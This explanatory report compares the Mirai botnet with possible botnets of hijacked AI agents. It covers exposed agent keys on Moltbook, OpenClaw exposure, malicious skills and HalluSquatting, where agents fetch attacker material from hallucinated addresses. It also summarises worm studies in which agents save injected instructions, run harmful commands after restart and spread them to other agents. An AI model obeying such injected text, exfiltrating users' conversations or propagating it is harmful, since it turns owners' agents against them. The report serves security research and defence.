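The researchers and reporters described no uses of the flaw other than tests. Wiz edited one post to prove that it could. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that the news site 404 Media confirmed the keys were exposed and ran a demonstration with the permission of Jameson O'Reilly, a researcher who had independently found the same flaw. Malicious use is hard to rule out because anyone could have altered posts while the database was open.

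Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook blocked access to the agents' keys 83 minutes later. Outsiders could still edit posts until 00:44 the next day, and Moltbook closed the last exposed tables at 01:00. Keys that someone had already copied would still work, so Moltbook also went offline temporarily and reset every agent's key. BeyondMachines had reported that resetting all the keys would be almost impossible without locking out the owners, because the site had no other way to send them new ones.

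### One account for many agents

A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. A company can create one for each agent or let 50 agents share one. Sharing is easier to set up, but anyone who steals the login can reach everything that any of the 50 agents can, and the activity log shows the same name for all of them. Companies also rarely change shared passwords, because they would have to simultaneously update every program that uses one.

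The Drift theft shows what an intruder can do with a program's login, although each customer there had a separate one. At Cloudflare, the thief used the access the company had set up for the chatbot, and so looked like an authorised program. Krebs on Security quotes Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack as saying that such attacks often go unnoticed because the attacker uses only the access the account already has. If 50 busy agents had shared the login, the thief's requests would have been even harder to pick out.

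Some evidence suggests that attackers also look for keys that many AI programs share. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes a campaign, detected by Amazon, in which attackers used an AI tool to search for two kinds of AI software exposed to the internet. One, LiteLLM, is a gateway through which many programs reach AI models, and it holds the keys to those models. Amazon saw the campaign through decoy servers, so it knows what the attackers wanted but not how often they succeeded elsewhere. A stolen model key would let them run the model at the owner's expense, but it would not by itself let them give orders to the agents that use the gateway.

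### Cancelling a key

The strongest objection to comparing these keys with Mirai's passwords is that a company can cancel a central key in minutes. Nobody could do that with a factory password, because it was stored in hundreds of thousands of separate cameras, most of which had no good way to receive a fix. Salesloft and Salesforce cut off every Drift connection to Salesforce in one day. An attacker who controlled 100,000 agents through one central key could lose them all at once.

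But a company can cancel a key only after it learns something is wrong. The quick repairs at ServiceNow and Moltbook began when a researcher reported the problem. In the Drift case a thief found the keys first, and Salesloft cancelled them two days after the last misuse Google had recorded. Cloudflare's data had been stolen three days before the cancellation, and Cloudflare did not learn of the theft until three days after it. Because the copying took only about three minutes, faster cancellation would have helped only if someone had noticed the thief during the days of preparation.

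Attackers may also be starting to find exposed keys faster than the owners can cancel them. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) makes this claim about keys that programmers accidentally publish, but it is weak evidence on its own because GitGuardian, which sells tools for dealing with leaked keys, sponsored the article and employs its author. The Drift thief did search the stolen data for more keys, though, and each victim then had to find and replace its own exposed keys.

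An intruder may also keep access after the original key stops working. Costello's test at ServiceNow ended with a new administrator account, which would have remained after the company replaced the shared secret. The company would also have had to find that account and anything else the intruder had changed.

A vendor also cannot cancel a shared secret centrally when customers run the software themselves. A secret built into each copy stays valid there until the customer installs an update, much as the passwords Mirai used kept working on each camera until someone changed them.

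## Software and models shared by many machines

The first versions of Mirai logged in to machines with a password, but a flaw in a program can let an attacker into every machine that runs it, whatever their passwords. Security specialists call a large population of machines running the same software a monoculture, after the farming term for growing a single crop. AI agents can share a framework (the program that connects a model to its tools), the add-ons that extend the framework, or the model itself.

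### The monoculture debate

Early worries about shared software were about Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, a report for a computer industry association, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) blamed the internet's fragility on Microsoft's near-monopoly in operating systems and the complexity of its code. Geer then lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @stake (CIO Insight, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006).

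Geer explained his reasoning in *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Dave Aucsmith. His main concern was what he called cascade failure, in which each infected computer attacks others. Such an attack spreads most easily when all the computers are alike, because whatever worked on the first will work on the rest, and the attacker only has to find them. Geer also thought a monoculture gets more expensive to protect over time, like a field that needs more pesticide every year. He recommended using a greater variety of systems.

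Aucsmith replied that if a company used several kinds of computer, it would have to rewrite its own programs for each kind, and its systems would become much more complicated to run. He pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets because it makes buying and maintaining aircraft cheaper, even though this raises the chance that one design defect grounds the whole fleet.

Aucsmith did not mention that a monoculture also has a security advantage, since one fix can repair every copy. The benefit of variety also depends on how many machines an attacker needs. Suppose that 100,000 agents run on one framework, and that any framework has a 10% chance each year of a flaw serious enough for a takeover. All 100,000 agents then have a 10% chance of being open to attack together. If the agents are instead split evenly among ten unrelated frameworks, the average number exposed is the same. The chance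 that all ten frameworks have such a flaw in the same year is only one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65%. Variety would therefore make a botnet of 100,000 agents very unlikely, but it would give more opportunities to an attacker who needs only 10,000.

The example assumes that the frameworks' flaws are independent. If all ten use the same model or include the same code, they may share a flaw.

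In March 2006, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code differently on each computer, so that an attack written for one might fail on another. CIO Insight reported that Geer felt vindicated but still considered Microsoft's dominance as risky as before.

### The Deutsche Telekom outage

In November 2016 a new version of Mirai began to use a software flaw as well as passwords. Internet providers often manage their customers' routers remotely, and some routers would run commands that a stranger sent to the management system. Ullrich (2016), in *TR-069 NewNTPServer Exploits*, writes that on 7 November someone published the flaw for a router from the Irish provider Eir, with a working demonstration. The researcher Darren Martyn later said he had found 48 vulnerable devices. The same flaw was therefore present in many products, including some from different manufacturers.

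On Sunday 27 November, about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers, 4.5% of the company's customer base according to DW, began to lose their connections. Krebs on Security (2016) reported that the new Mirai had infected their routers, but Deutsche Telekom said the attackers had tried to infect the routers and failed, in a statement quoted in CircleID's *Germany’s Leading ISP Deutsche Telekom Under Cyberattack, Close to 900K Customers Affected* (2016). The company said a coding error in the attackers' program had made the routers crash.

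Outside tests support the company's claim that the infection failed, but they suggest a different cause. The security firm Comsecuris tested one of the affected models and found that it did not have the flaw. However, the router slowed down and hung under even moderate traffic, so Mirai's repeated attempts to connect may have been enough to stop it. G DATA's *Why hacking routers is worthwhile* (2016) also attributes the outage to the volume of requests from infected devices looking for new victims. If that is right, these routers shared a weakness that made them crash but did not help an attacker control them.

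The figure of 900,000 is the number of customers who lost service. It does not measure the botnet's growth, because a crashed router cannot send traffic or receive commands. The outage also hurt the controller by alerting a large company and the German government to the attack.

The flaw did bring in other devices. Ullrich found that most of the scanning devices he could identify were made by Zyxel, which also made the Eir router. He guessed that the flaw had added one to two million devices to Mirai, but this was almost certainly too high. He had recorded about 600,000 addresses scanning for the flaw, and many of the devices behind them could have been infected through passwords instead. The USENIX team later put the peak of the whole botnet at about 600,000 devices.

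Deutsche Telekom had a fix ready by Monday. SC Media's *Mirai variant caused German telecom disruption* reports that the company told customers to unplug their routers for 30 seconds, after which the update would install automatically. But even a provider-managed router can become hard to repair. Krebs on Security reported that the new Mirai variant turned off the remote management system on the routers it infected, so the provider could no longer update them that way.

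### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, one of the personal assistants that Rehberger turned into a "prompt-based botnet", is free software that people run on their own machines and connect to services such as email and calendars. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of copies visible from the internet rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week at the end of January 2026.

Later counts vary widely. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies of OpenClaw at 28,663 internet addresses, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the company considered 63% of them vulnerable. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reports more than 135,000 on 12 February, well above other counts published that day. The difference probably has more to do with counting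 methods than with new users. In October, Censys counted just over 54,000 exposed control panels, according to ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), an automated summary of an Axios article.

Censys found that most of the copies it could reach required a token before they would show or do anything. But a token is useful only if the software checks it properly, and Tenable's *Agentic AI security* lists an early flaw that let outsiders bypass the login, as well as three flaws through which an attacker could run commands. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a case from 25 January in which a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels that gave access to credentials and let the researcher run commands.

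OpenClaw's popularity has also attracted people who look for flaws to fix. The security company Trail of Bits found 24 in an audit, two of them serious and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the developers have corrected all those that needed action. The advantage of a monoculture is that one audit improves the software for everyone who installs the new version, whereas smaller projects would each need their own.

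Counts of exposed copies leave out agents that an attacker can reach in other ways. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, August 2026) described a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's tool for setting up OpenClaw together with a model on the owner's machine. A malicious website could reach the program that ran the model and plant lasting instructions in the agent. An internet scan would not have shown these agents as exposed.

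### Zerobot and n8n

A descendant of Mirai has already attacked n8n, software that connects services such as Slack, Google Drive and databases, and that many companies now use to link those services to AI models. Because n8n stores the keys to all the services it connects, a break-in can expose much more than one server.

The botnet, called Zerobot, tried to infect Akamai's decoy n8n servers from mid-January 2026. Lefton (2026), in *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform*, reports that the flaw Zerobot used had become public only a month earlier, and that a working demonstration was available to anyone. Zerobot also targeted a model of home router, a more typical target for Mirai. It tried to install much the same malware on both, in versions for many types of processor, and the malware could carry out denial-of-service attacks.

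Zerobot therefore treated n8n servers as ordinary computers to add to its botnet. Lefton warned that an intruder could go further, for example by stealing the keys or moving to other machines in the company, but the malware Akamai captured was built to send traffic. This is more like a company's server joining a botnet of cameras than like someone hijacking the company's agents.

The number of servers Zerobot infected is unknown because decoys record only attempts. An attacker also needed an ordinary user's login to use the flaw, so a server with the flawed version was not necessarily open to Zerobot. Lefton expected botnets of this kind to stay smaller than the most notorious ones, though they could still make money for their operators.

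There are still many possible targets, however. Censys counted 113,926 n8n servers on the public internet in July 2026, more than twice as many as OpenClaw, which came second among AI products. Hinton (2026) reports in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* that Censys could read the version number on 89% of them, and that 76% of those had at least one critical flaw. That comes to about 77,000 servers, around an eighth of Mirai's peak. Some of the flaws may be hard to exploit, and Censys cautions that an exposed server is not necessarily vulnerable or compromised.

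Critical flaws in n8n had been public since December 2025, but in July most of the servers whose version Censys could read still had at least one of them. This weakens the argument that one fix repairs every copy, because a fix helps only if someone installs it or the software updates itself. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar pattern across the internet, with the number of very old software versions hardly changing.

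### Malicious add-ons

An attacker can also reach many agents through add-ons that their owners choose to install. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are small packages of instructions, and sometimes code, for doing a new task. Anyone can publish one on ClawHub, the official marketplace. Spira, Cohen and colleagues found more than 56,000 skills there in 2026, when they tested the marketplace for their work on agentic botnets.

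Criminals have also published malicious skills, and Spira and colleagues cite a count of 824. In June 2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more, including two that installed programs that steal information from Apple computers. These attacks fit an older pattern in which criminals disguise malware as something useful, and they target the owner's computer more than the agent.

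A skill can reach many agents without any scanning. The second most popular skill on ClawHub had 212,000 installs, about a third of the number of devices in Mirai at its peak. If an attacker took over a popular author's account and released a harmful new version, everyone who updated would receive it from a source they already trusted. Fewer agents would be at risk than the number of installs, because some people install a skill twice or stop using it.

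ClawHub can remove a harmful skill for everyone, which prevents new installs but may not delete existing copies. It also scans skills automatically before people can download them. Spira and colleagues cite other research in which fairly simple tricks got past similar scanners.

### Exposed model servers

Some owners run the model itself on their own machines. Many use Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting, and many have. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by Censys and the security company SentinelOne, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

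That total, like the 55.4 million addresses in the Mirai study, is larger than the number online at any one time. More than a third of the Ollama servers appeared only once. About 23,000 were each observed more than 100 times, and these accounted for three-quarters of all observations. A controller who needed machines that stay online would have had closer to 23,000 to choose from than 175,000.

The servers belong to thousands of networks, but the models on them vary much less. Meta's Llama was the most common family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. Nearly half the servers had a model compressed in the same format. SentinelLABS calls this a "brittle monoculture" and warns that a flaw in how these compressed models process text could affect a large share of the servers at once, though it did not find such a flaw.

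Not every exposed server has an agent on it. Almost half of them returned a label indicating that their models could use tools, which SentinelLABS treats as a sign that the servers can run code or contact other systems. But the label only means that a model can use tools if a program provides them. An attacker who finds such a server may get only a free model that answers questions, which would be more like stealing computing time than hijacking an agent.

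Like Mirai's cameras, the Ollama servers would be hard to clean up. Many are on home connections, and the researchers could not identify the network type for nearly a fifth of them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, but a company that has released an open model cannot change the copies on other people's computers and may have no way to contact those people.

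### Mistakes that models have in common

Models can also share a weakness that is not a software flaw, because different models often make the same mistakes. The clearest test of this is the July 2026 study by Spira and colleagues, who looked at what happens when someone asks an agent for a piece of software by name. The model has to supply the full address, and if it makes one up, the agent may fetch something a stranger has published there. Any instructions in that material could act as a prompt injection. The researchers named the attack HalluSquatting, after "hallucination", the usual word for something a model confidently makes up.

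The researchers asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the addresses of 15 software projects, 100 times for each project and model. For five well-known projects from 2018 or earlier, the models were wrong less than 1% of the time. For ten popular projects created in 2025, they were wrong 92.4% of the time. The researchers think this is because most of the newer projects did not exist when the companies collected their training data. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and will get more of these addresses right, but some software will always be newer than a model's training data.

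The models were often wrong in the same way. For one project, which the researchers tested separately, five of the six models gave the same incorrect address in 76% to 87% of their answers. Different companies built these models, so an owner who switched from one to another for variety would have gained little. On other projects the answers varied more, and one model could produce dozens of different addresses for the same name.

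The researchers then tested six coding tools (Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, Copilot Chat and Cline) and three personal assistants (OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw). They counted an attack as successful if the agent fetched their material and followed the instructions in it. In some tests the agent had to run a program, and in others it had to misuse its own tools, for example by sending out the user's conversation.

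The attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of runs with the coding tools and in 40% to 100% with the assistants, depending on the product, the model and the type of attack. These ranges are imprecise because the researchers ran each combination only 20 times for the coding tools and ten times for the assistants. Four successes in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, and ten in ten with a rate as low as 69%. The researchers also tested all the coding tools on the same project, which models were known to get wrong.

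The researchers carried out the harmful steps only on their own machines and did not build a botnet. Anyone else who fetched their material got a working copy of the real software. This was responsible, but it meant they did not test whether GitHub or ClawHub would have caught a harmful version. The study also cannot show how many people would ask for the right software at the right time. SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* notes that the size of such a botnet would depend on how often agents made the mistake. An attack that works one time in five would recruit 20,000 agents if 100,000 owners made the request, and 20 if 100 did.

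However, the same weakness could affect very different machines. Mirai's operators needed a password or flaw for each type of device, whereas a mistake in a model can affect both a Windows laptop and a Linux server if they have agents that use that model. For this reason, SecurityWeek expects the machines in an agentic botnet to be much more varied than Mirai's. A company that followed Geer's advice and bought several kinds of computer would still have a monoculture if all its agents relied on models that make the same mistakes.

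The agent's software also made a large difference. With Cursor CLI, a command-line coding tool, the agent gave the correct address 93.4% of the time when it searched the web before fetching anything, and a wrong one 99.1% of the time when it didn't search. Some models searched much more often than others. On the newer projects, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and never gave a wrong address, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% and was wrong in 71.5%. The wording of the request also mattered, but no wording was safe with every model.

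A fairly simple remedy would be for the developer of a coding tool to make the tool look up every address before using it. This would prevent most of these mistakes for all the tool's users, whichever model they had chosen. The remaining difficulty is deciding who should make the change. Several companies told the researchers that the problem was outside the scope of their security programmes. GitHub said that it came from the behaviour of models and agents, and Anthropic said that the agents were other companies' products. OpenClaw considered owners responsible for installing only skills they trust.

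None of those who replied announced a finished fix. Google passed the report to the team responsible for the product, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards. ClawHub went furthest and said it was considering reserving the names most likely to cause confusion and making agents check a skill's details before installing it.

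## How fast recruitment spreads

A shared weakness limits how many machines an attacker can take over. How quickly the attacker gets them depends on how the recruiting works.

In a worm, every infected machine searches for more victims, so a large botnet grows faster than a small one. A poisoned source, such as a web page or add-on that contains an attacker's instructions, recruits only the agents that happen to read it, and it gains no readers as the botnet grows. HalluSquatting, which relies on software addresses that models make up, would recruit agents this way. An attacker who controls a central point, such as a single server that stores a fleet's keys, can reach the whole fleet as fast as a program can log in.

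Only a worm grows by doubling. Suppose a poisoned web page hijacks 200 agents a day, or 4,000 in 20 days. A worm that starts with one agent and doubles every day will have hijacked fewer agents than the web page until the 12th day, but more than a million after 20 days, if there are that many to infect.

Mirai was mostly a worm, except that infected devices only found the next victims and the attackers' loader had to infect them. A loader working at full capacity would have added the same number of devices every hour, no matter how many infected devices were scanning.

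### The logistic equation

The simplest description of a worm's growth is the logistic equation, which biologists also use for populations that run out of room:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

I is the number of infected machines at time t, and dI/dt is how fast that number is rising, in machines per hour. N is the number of machines the worm could infect. β (beta) is the number of new infections each infected machine causes per hour when almost all the vulnerable machines are still clean. The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that are still clean. It falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the worm spreads, and more of the worm's attempts reach machines it has already infected.

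While I is small compared with N, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = βI. Its solution is I = I₀e^(βt), where I₀ is the initial value of I. The number of infected machines has doubled when e^(βt) equals 2, so the doubling time is ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β.

β depends on how often an infected machine contacts others and on the chance that a contact leads to an infection. Nearly all of Mirai's contacts failed, because an internet address picked at random rarely belongs to a vulnerable device. An AI agent may contact far fewer machines, but more of those contacts could succeed.

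### Mirai's first day

Antonakakis and colleagues give Mirai's initial doubling time as 75 minutes. That makes β about 0.55 per hour, so each infected device would have added another roughly every 1.8 hours.

The counts from the first day do not fit steady doubling, however. In the first minute 834 devices began scanning, and within ten minutes there were 11,000, a doubling about every two and a half minutes. If the botnet had then doubled every 75 minutes, it would have reached 64,500 devices after another 2.6 doublings, or 3.2 hours. It took about 20 hours, or nearly eight hours per doubling.

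The 75-minute doubling time therefore makes more sense as an average. Growing from one device to 64,500 takes almost exactly 16 doublings, and 20 hours divided by 16 is 75 minutes, which is probably how the researchers got the figure.

The fast start may have come from the two-hour scan shortly before, which could have given the loader a list of vulnerable devices to infect immediately. The slowdown is harder to explain, but Mirai was not running out of devices. If N was 250,000, the middle of the range in which the botnet settled that September, the logistic equation still predicts 64,500 infections after only 3.6 hours.

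Some earlier worms grew faster than Mirai. Code Red doubled every 37 minutes in 2001, and Blaster every nine minutes in 2003. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that Mirai was slower because the infected devices had weak processors and connections, because it guessed only a few passwords on each visit, or because the loader could not keep up. Most of the devices scanned at less than 250 bytes per second. SQL Slammer, also from 2003, scanned about 6,000 times as fast.

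The researchers give these reasons for Mirai's modest initial growth, but an overloaded loader could also explain why growth slowed after the first ten minutes. From then until hour 20, the botnet gained an average of 2,700 devices an hour.

### The plateau and the peak

In September 2016 the botnet settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. By the logistic equation, a worm stops growing only when it has infected every vulnerable machine. Mirai probably stopped short of that, because restarting a device removed the infection until another device found it again. If a fraction γ (gamma) of the infected machines recovers each hour, the equation becomes:

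dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

The number of infected machines then levels off at N(1 − γ/β), where new infections equal recoveries. If β is 0.55 and a tenth of the infected machines recover each hour (γ = 0.1), a worm would level off at about 82% of N. If γ is larger than β, the worm dies out.

The number of devices a botnet can infect may also change as it spreads. On 26 November 2016, a new version of Mirai began exploiting the router flaw behind the Deutsche Telekom outage. This gave it a new group of devices to infect, and within days the number of infected devices peaked at about 600,000. By late February 2017 it had fallen to roughly 100,000. Infections on Telefónica Colombia, once the most heavily infected network, had fallen by 98.5%, probably because the company intervened.

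### The chance that one agent infects another

Researchers showed in 2024 that an attacker's text could copy itself between AI systems. Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, spread between email assistants that stored incoming messages and drew on them when writing new ones. Prompt Infection spread between models that sent each other messages directly. *AgentWorm* describes the assistants in the Morris II test as simplified and notes that the attack did not gain lasting control of them.

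*AgentWorm* used unmodified copies of OpenClaw, all on one computer in an isolated network. The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the new agent saved the attacker's instructions, carried out a harmful command after a restart and passed the instructions on. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5.

Those rates allow for up to three attempts on the same agent. On the first attempt, the worm succeeded 22% of the time with Kimi-K2.5 and 62% with MiniMax-M2.5. The three-attempt rates apply to agents that share a chat for weeks, and the first-attempt rates apply to agents that meet once.

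In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested brief meetings between two agents whose conversation was wiped afterwards. An infected agent could pass on the attacker's text later only if it had saved the text in a file. In 88% of infections, the agent saved it in the file that the software loads at the start of every session, and these agents infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved it elsewhere infected the next agent only 17% of the time, mostly because they ignored the file when they next started.

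If p is the chance of infecting an agent at each meeting, the worm grows only if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others on average. That is about two others if p is 55% and about six if p is 17%.

The model made a large difference here as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports success rates of 100% with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both are small, older models, and Zha and Wang have left a fuller comparison for a later version.

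### Surviving the next copy

Every device infected with Mirai received an exact copy of the program built for its type of processor. An AI agent that passes on an attacker's message may shorten or rephrase it, so the message may stop working after it has spread from agent to agent a few times.

*AgentWorm* measured how far recruitment spread in 90 chains of up to five hops. When agents passed the instructions on in their own messages, the average chain ended after three hops, because the wording grew vaguer and less commanding. Chains averaged 4.1 hops when agents passed on a link to a web page, and 4.8 when they recommended an OpenClaw skill. The page and the skill stayed the same however many agents had recommended them. But a worm that spreads through a link or skill depends on a central copy, which a hosting company or marketplace could take down.

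A message can also keep spreading after it has lost its purpose. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed chains for up to ten hops, and some messages reached the end mostly intact, while others changed. One began as propaganda for American dominance and ended as a remark about the kind of computer the agents were running on. If a controller's orders changed like this, thousands of agents could be infected without doing anything useful for the controller.

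Zha and Wang found that a worm could cross from one agent framework to another. They tested three frameworks, which they do not name because the developers are still fixing them. The worm spread three hops within each framework and three hops across frameworks. The agents only needed to share a messaging channel, so choosing an unusual framework would not protect an owner from this kind of worm.

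An attack can spread between agents that have no direct contact with each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people who each had a private assistant and exchanged ordinary documents, such as reports. Groups in the main data set had three to 12 assistants. One assistant read a poisoned document, remembered the instructions and put them into the next document it wrote, which a colleague's assistant then read. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, a more recent model than those in the other studies, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants and spread through chains of up to eight hops. The people, documents and tasks were artificial. The main version of the attack needed the assistants to send their documents to an outside service run by the attacker, so a company that blocked such connections would have stopped that version.

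### How often agents meet

Most of these experiments measured the chance of infection and the length of the chain, but not how long the spread took. The doubling time also depends on how often infected agents contact uninfected ones.

Many agents wake on a schedule to check for work, and Zha and Wang found that this schedule determined how fast their worm spread. If each infected agent woke every 30 minutes and infected one new agent each time, the number of infected agents would double every 30 minutes, much faster than Mirai's average. Zha and Wang conclude that a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes if the agents woke often enough, but this extrapolates far beyond their own chains of three hops.

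The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* acted only when their users asked them to. If a user asks an assistant to read a colleague's report once a week, the virus can take a week to spread from one assistant to the next.

*AgentWorm* projects how its worm would spread among 40,000 copies of OpenClaw. The researchers assumed that every infected agent meets five others in each "interaction cycle" and that owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. With MiniMax-M2.5, an infected agent would at first infect 84% of the agents it met, or 4.2 per cycle, and the worm would reach nearly all the agents in seven or eight cycles. Even with Kimi-K2.5, infections would level off at about 95% of agents.

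The projection doesn't fix the length of a cycle. The outbreak would take a working day if a cycle lasted an hour, and about a week if it lasted a day. The result depends heavily on how quickly owners clean their agents. If they cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle, the worm would level off at between 37% and 58% of agents, depending on the model. If each agent also met only one other per cycle, a worm with the average success rate would die out.

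### Contacts, differences and a changing population

The logistic equation works best when any infected machine can reach any vulnerable one. This was nearly true of Mirai, which probed addresses across most of the internet. An AI agent can reach only the agents that share a chat, a document or a website with it. In a company chat with 20 agents, a worm can double about four times, and then it can spread further only through an agent that also belongs to another group.

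Papadopoulos and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated team of six programming agents. When the first infected agent could message all five others, some messages spread widely. When it could reach only one, which then had to convince the rest, few of those messages got through.

A large shared site could speed up the spread, since thousands of agents might read one infected post. The researchers tested this on a copy of Moltbook, and their text-only worms failed. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and the unrelated posts around the attacker's text weakened its effect. The worm spread moderately well on one model, Gemini 3 Flash, after the researchers added a conventional program that overwrote the agent's files.

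The equation also treats all vulnerable machines as equally easy to infect. Suppose that four in five agents run on a model that always refuses, and the rest run on MiniMax-M2.5. An infected agent that meets five others per cycle would then infect an average of 0.84 agents per cycle instead of 4.2. If owners cleaned every infected agent after one cycle, the worm would die out. If they took ten cycles, each infected agent would have time to infect about eight others, and the worm would keep growing.

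An agent's settings matter as much as its model. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that isolates the agent's actions from the rest of the computer, and *AgentWorm* never succeeded when the sandbox was on. But none of the 82 OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers could read on GitHub had it turned on. Those files may not be typical of all owners, but they suggest that most agents are still vulnerable.

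Resistance can spread too. When Papadopoulos and colleagues gave agents a short warning about such messages, the agents became almost completely immune, and many persuaded the infected agent to delete the attacker's text. Nothing like this happened among Mirai's cameras, and the logistic equation has no term for it.

The number of vulnerable agents can change within days. Thousands of new owners install a popular assistant, and a company can switch all its agents to a different model overnight. But individual infections may last longer than Mirai's. In an *AgentWorm* test of 90 infected agents, the attacker's instructions remained in all 90 after five restarts.

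### A worm that uses an agent to break in

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that attacks ordinary computers. Each copy is an AI agent that examines a machine for weaknesses, breaks in and installs another copy of itself. The agents use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run it on the graphics processors of infected machines. Copies on weaker devices send their queries to those machines.

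The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, which included Linux and Windows computers and simulated Internet of Things devices. After seven days, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62%, and the longest chain of copies was seven generations. Individual attempts to break in succeeded only 44% of the time, usually because the agent wrote faulty attack code, but other copies kept trying.

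In the experiment, the worm spread to about three machines a day, far more slowly than Mirai did. Its growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the remaining machines proved harder to break into. But a network of 33 machines has room for only about five doublings, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the worm would grow on a large network.

The conditions were also unusually favourable to the worm. The researchers had put at least one known weakness on every machine and installed no security software. The copies shared a pool of processors outside the test network, so the worm did not have to set up the model on each new machine. In a separate test, it succeeded in setting up the model in 69% of 32 attempts.

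The worm matters for the comparison with Mirai mainly because its targets don't need to share a weakness. It worked out an attack for each machine, including machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Using a greater variety of systems would therefore slow the worm less than it would have slowed Mirai. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, notes that experts disagree about how much alarm the result justifies.

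### Outside the laboratory

These worms spread only in closed tests, and there appears to be no confirmed outbreak among other people's agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for one in real activity on Moltbook and found several attempts to start self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

Moltbook is only one site, and outsiders would find it much harder to notice a worm that spread through private chats or company documents. Still, recent warnings describe such worms as a future danger. In *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, Landymore (2026) reported in October that Anthropic thought AI worms might be able to take over smart home networks within months. These networks contain much the same kinds of device that Mirai infected in 2016.

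## How recruited machines are made to act together

Some attacks work only if most of the recruited machines take part at the same time. Synchronised action means that many machines do the same thing within a period short enough for the effects to add up. That period is seconds for a brief flood of traffic and could be days for some kinds of sabotage.

Machines can come to act together in four ways, three of which need a controller to set them up. With a live order, the controller sends a command and every listening machine carries it out. With a common clock, each machine already has its instructions and a time to follow them. With a common condition, each machine waits for some event, such as a particular phrase in a message, before acting. With a common cause, one event affects all the machines although nobody meant them to act together, as when a faulty update crashes every computer that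 installs it.

Mirai's attempts to infect routers caused the Deutsche Telekom outage of November 2016. Bursztein writes that the attacker, Daniel Kaye, said at his trial that he had never meant the routers to stop working. He wanted to control them quietly and use them in later attacks. A simultaneous failure of many machines is not, on its own, evidence that someone ordered them to fail.

### Mirai's orders

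Mirai coordinated its infected devices with live orders, each giving a target, a type of attack and a duration. Each device stayed connected to its command server and started sending traffic when an order arrived. The devices did not have to communicate with each other or keep track of the time.

Akamai's imitation device recorded about 64,000 of these orders from 484 command servers in five months. There were far fewer attacks than orders, because a server often repeated an order in quick succession and several servers often sent the same one. Antonakakis and colleagues merged matching orders that came within 90 seconds of each other, which left 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. The true total was probably higher, since the device could contact only the servers that Akamai had found in captured copies of Mirai.

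Many orders were for very short attacks. On 21 October, the day of the attack on Dyn, the imitation device received 23 orders against the company between 11:07 and 16:55 UTC. Most of the first 21 were for floods of about 25 seconds, and the last two were for floods of one hour and five hours. A device that responded half a minute late would have missed all of a 25-second flood but almost none of a five-hour one.

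Records from another victim, Krebs on Security, suggest that the devices could join an attack quickly. A flood against the site on 25 September lasted one minute, and Google counted 158,839 addresses taking part, nearly all of which had also been scanning as Mirai did.

The traffic also has to arrive at one place. Mirai's operators could target a range of addresses, and one order targeted every address on the internet. Antonakakis and colleagues think such attacks had little effect because the addresses far outnumbered the infected devices.

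### Why timing matters for a flood

OVH reported a peak of about 1 terabit per second from 145,000 devices. That is about 7 megabits per second per device, roughly what a single high-definition video stream can use.

Suppose each device had sent traffic at that rate for one minute of a day, with each picking its minute at random. A day has 1,440 minutes, so about 100 devices would have been active at any moment. Their combined traffic would have averaged 1,000 Gbps divided by 1,440, or 0.7 Gbps, and would rarely have exceeded 1 Gbps. OVH once advertised an attack-filtering system with a total capacity of 480 Gbps, nearly 700 times that average. If all the devices had sent in the same minute, the same total amount of data would have produced traffic of twice the system's capacity.

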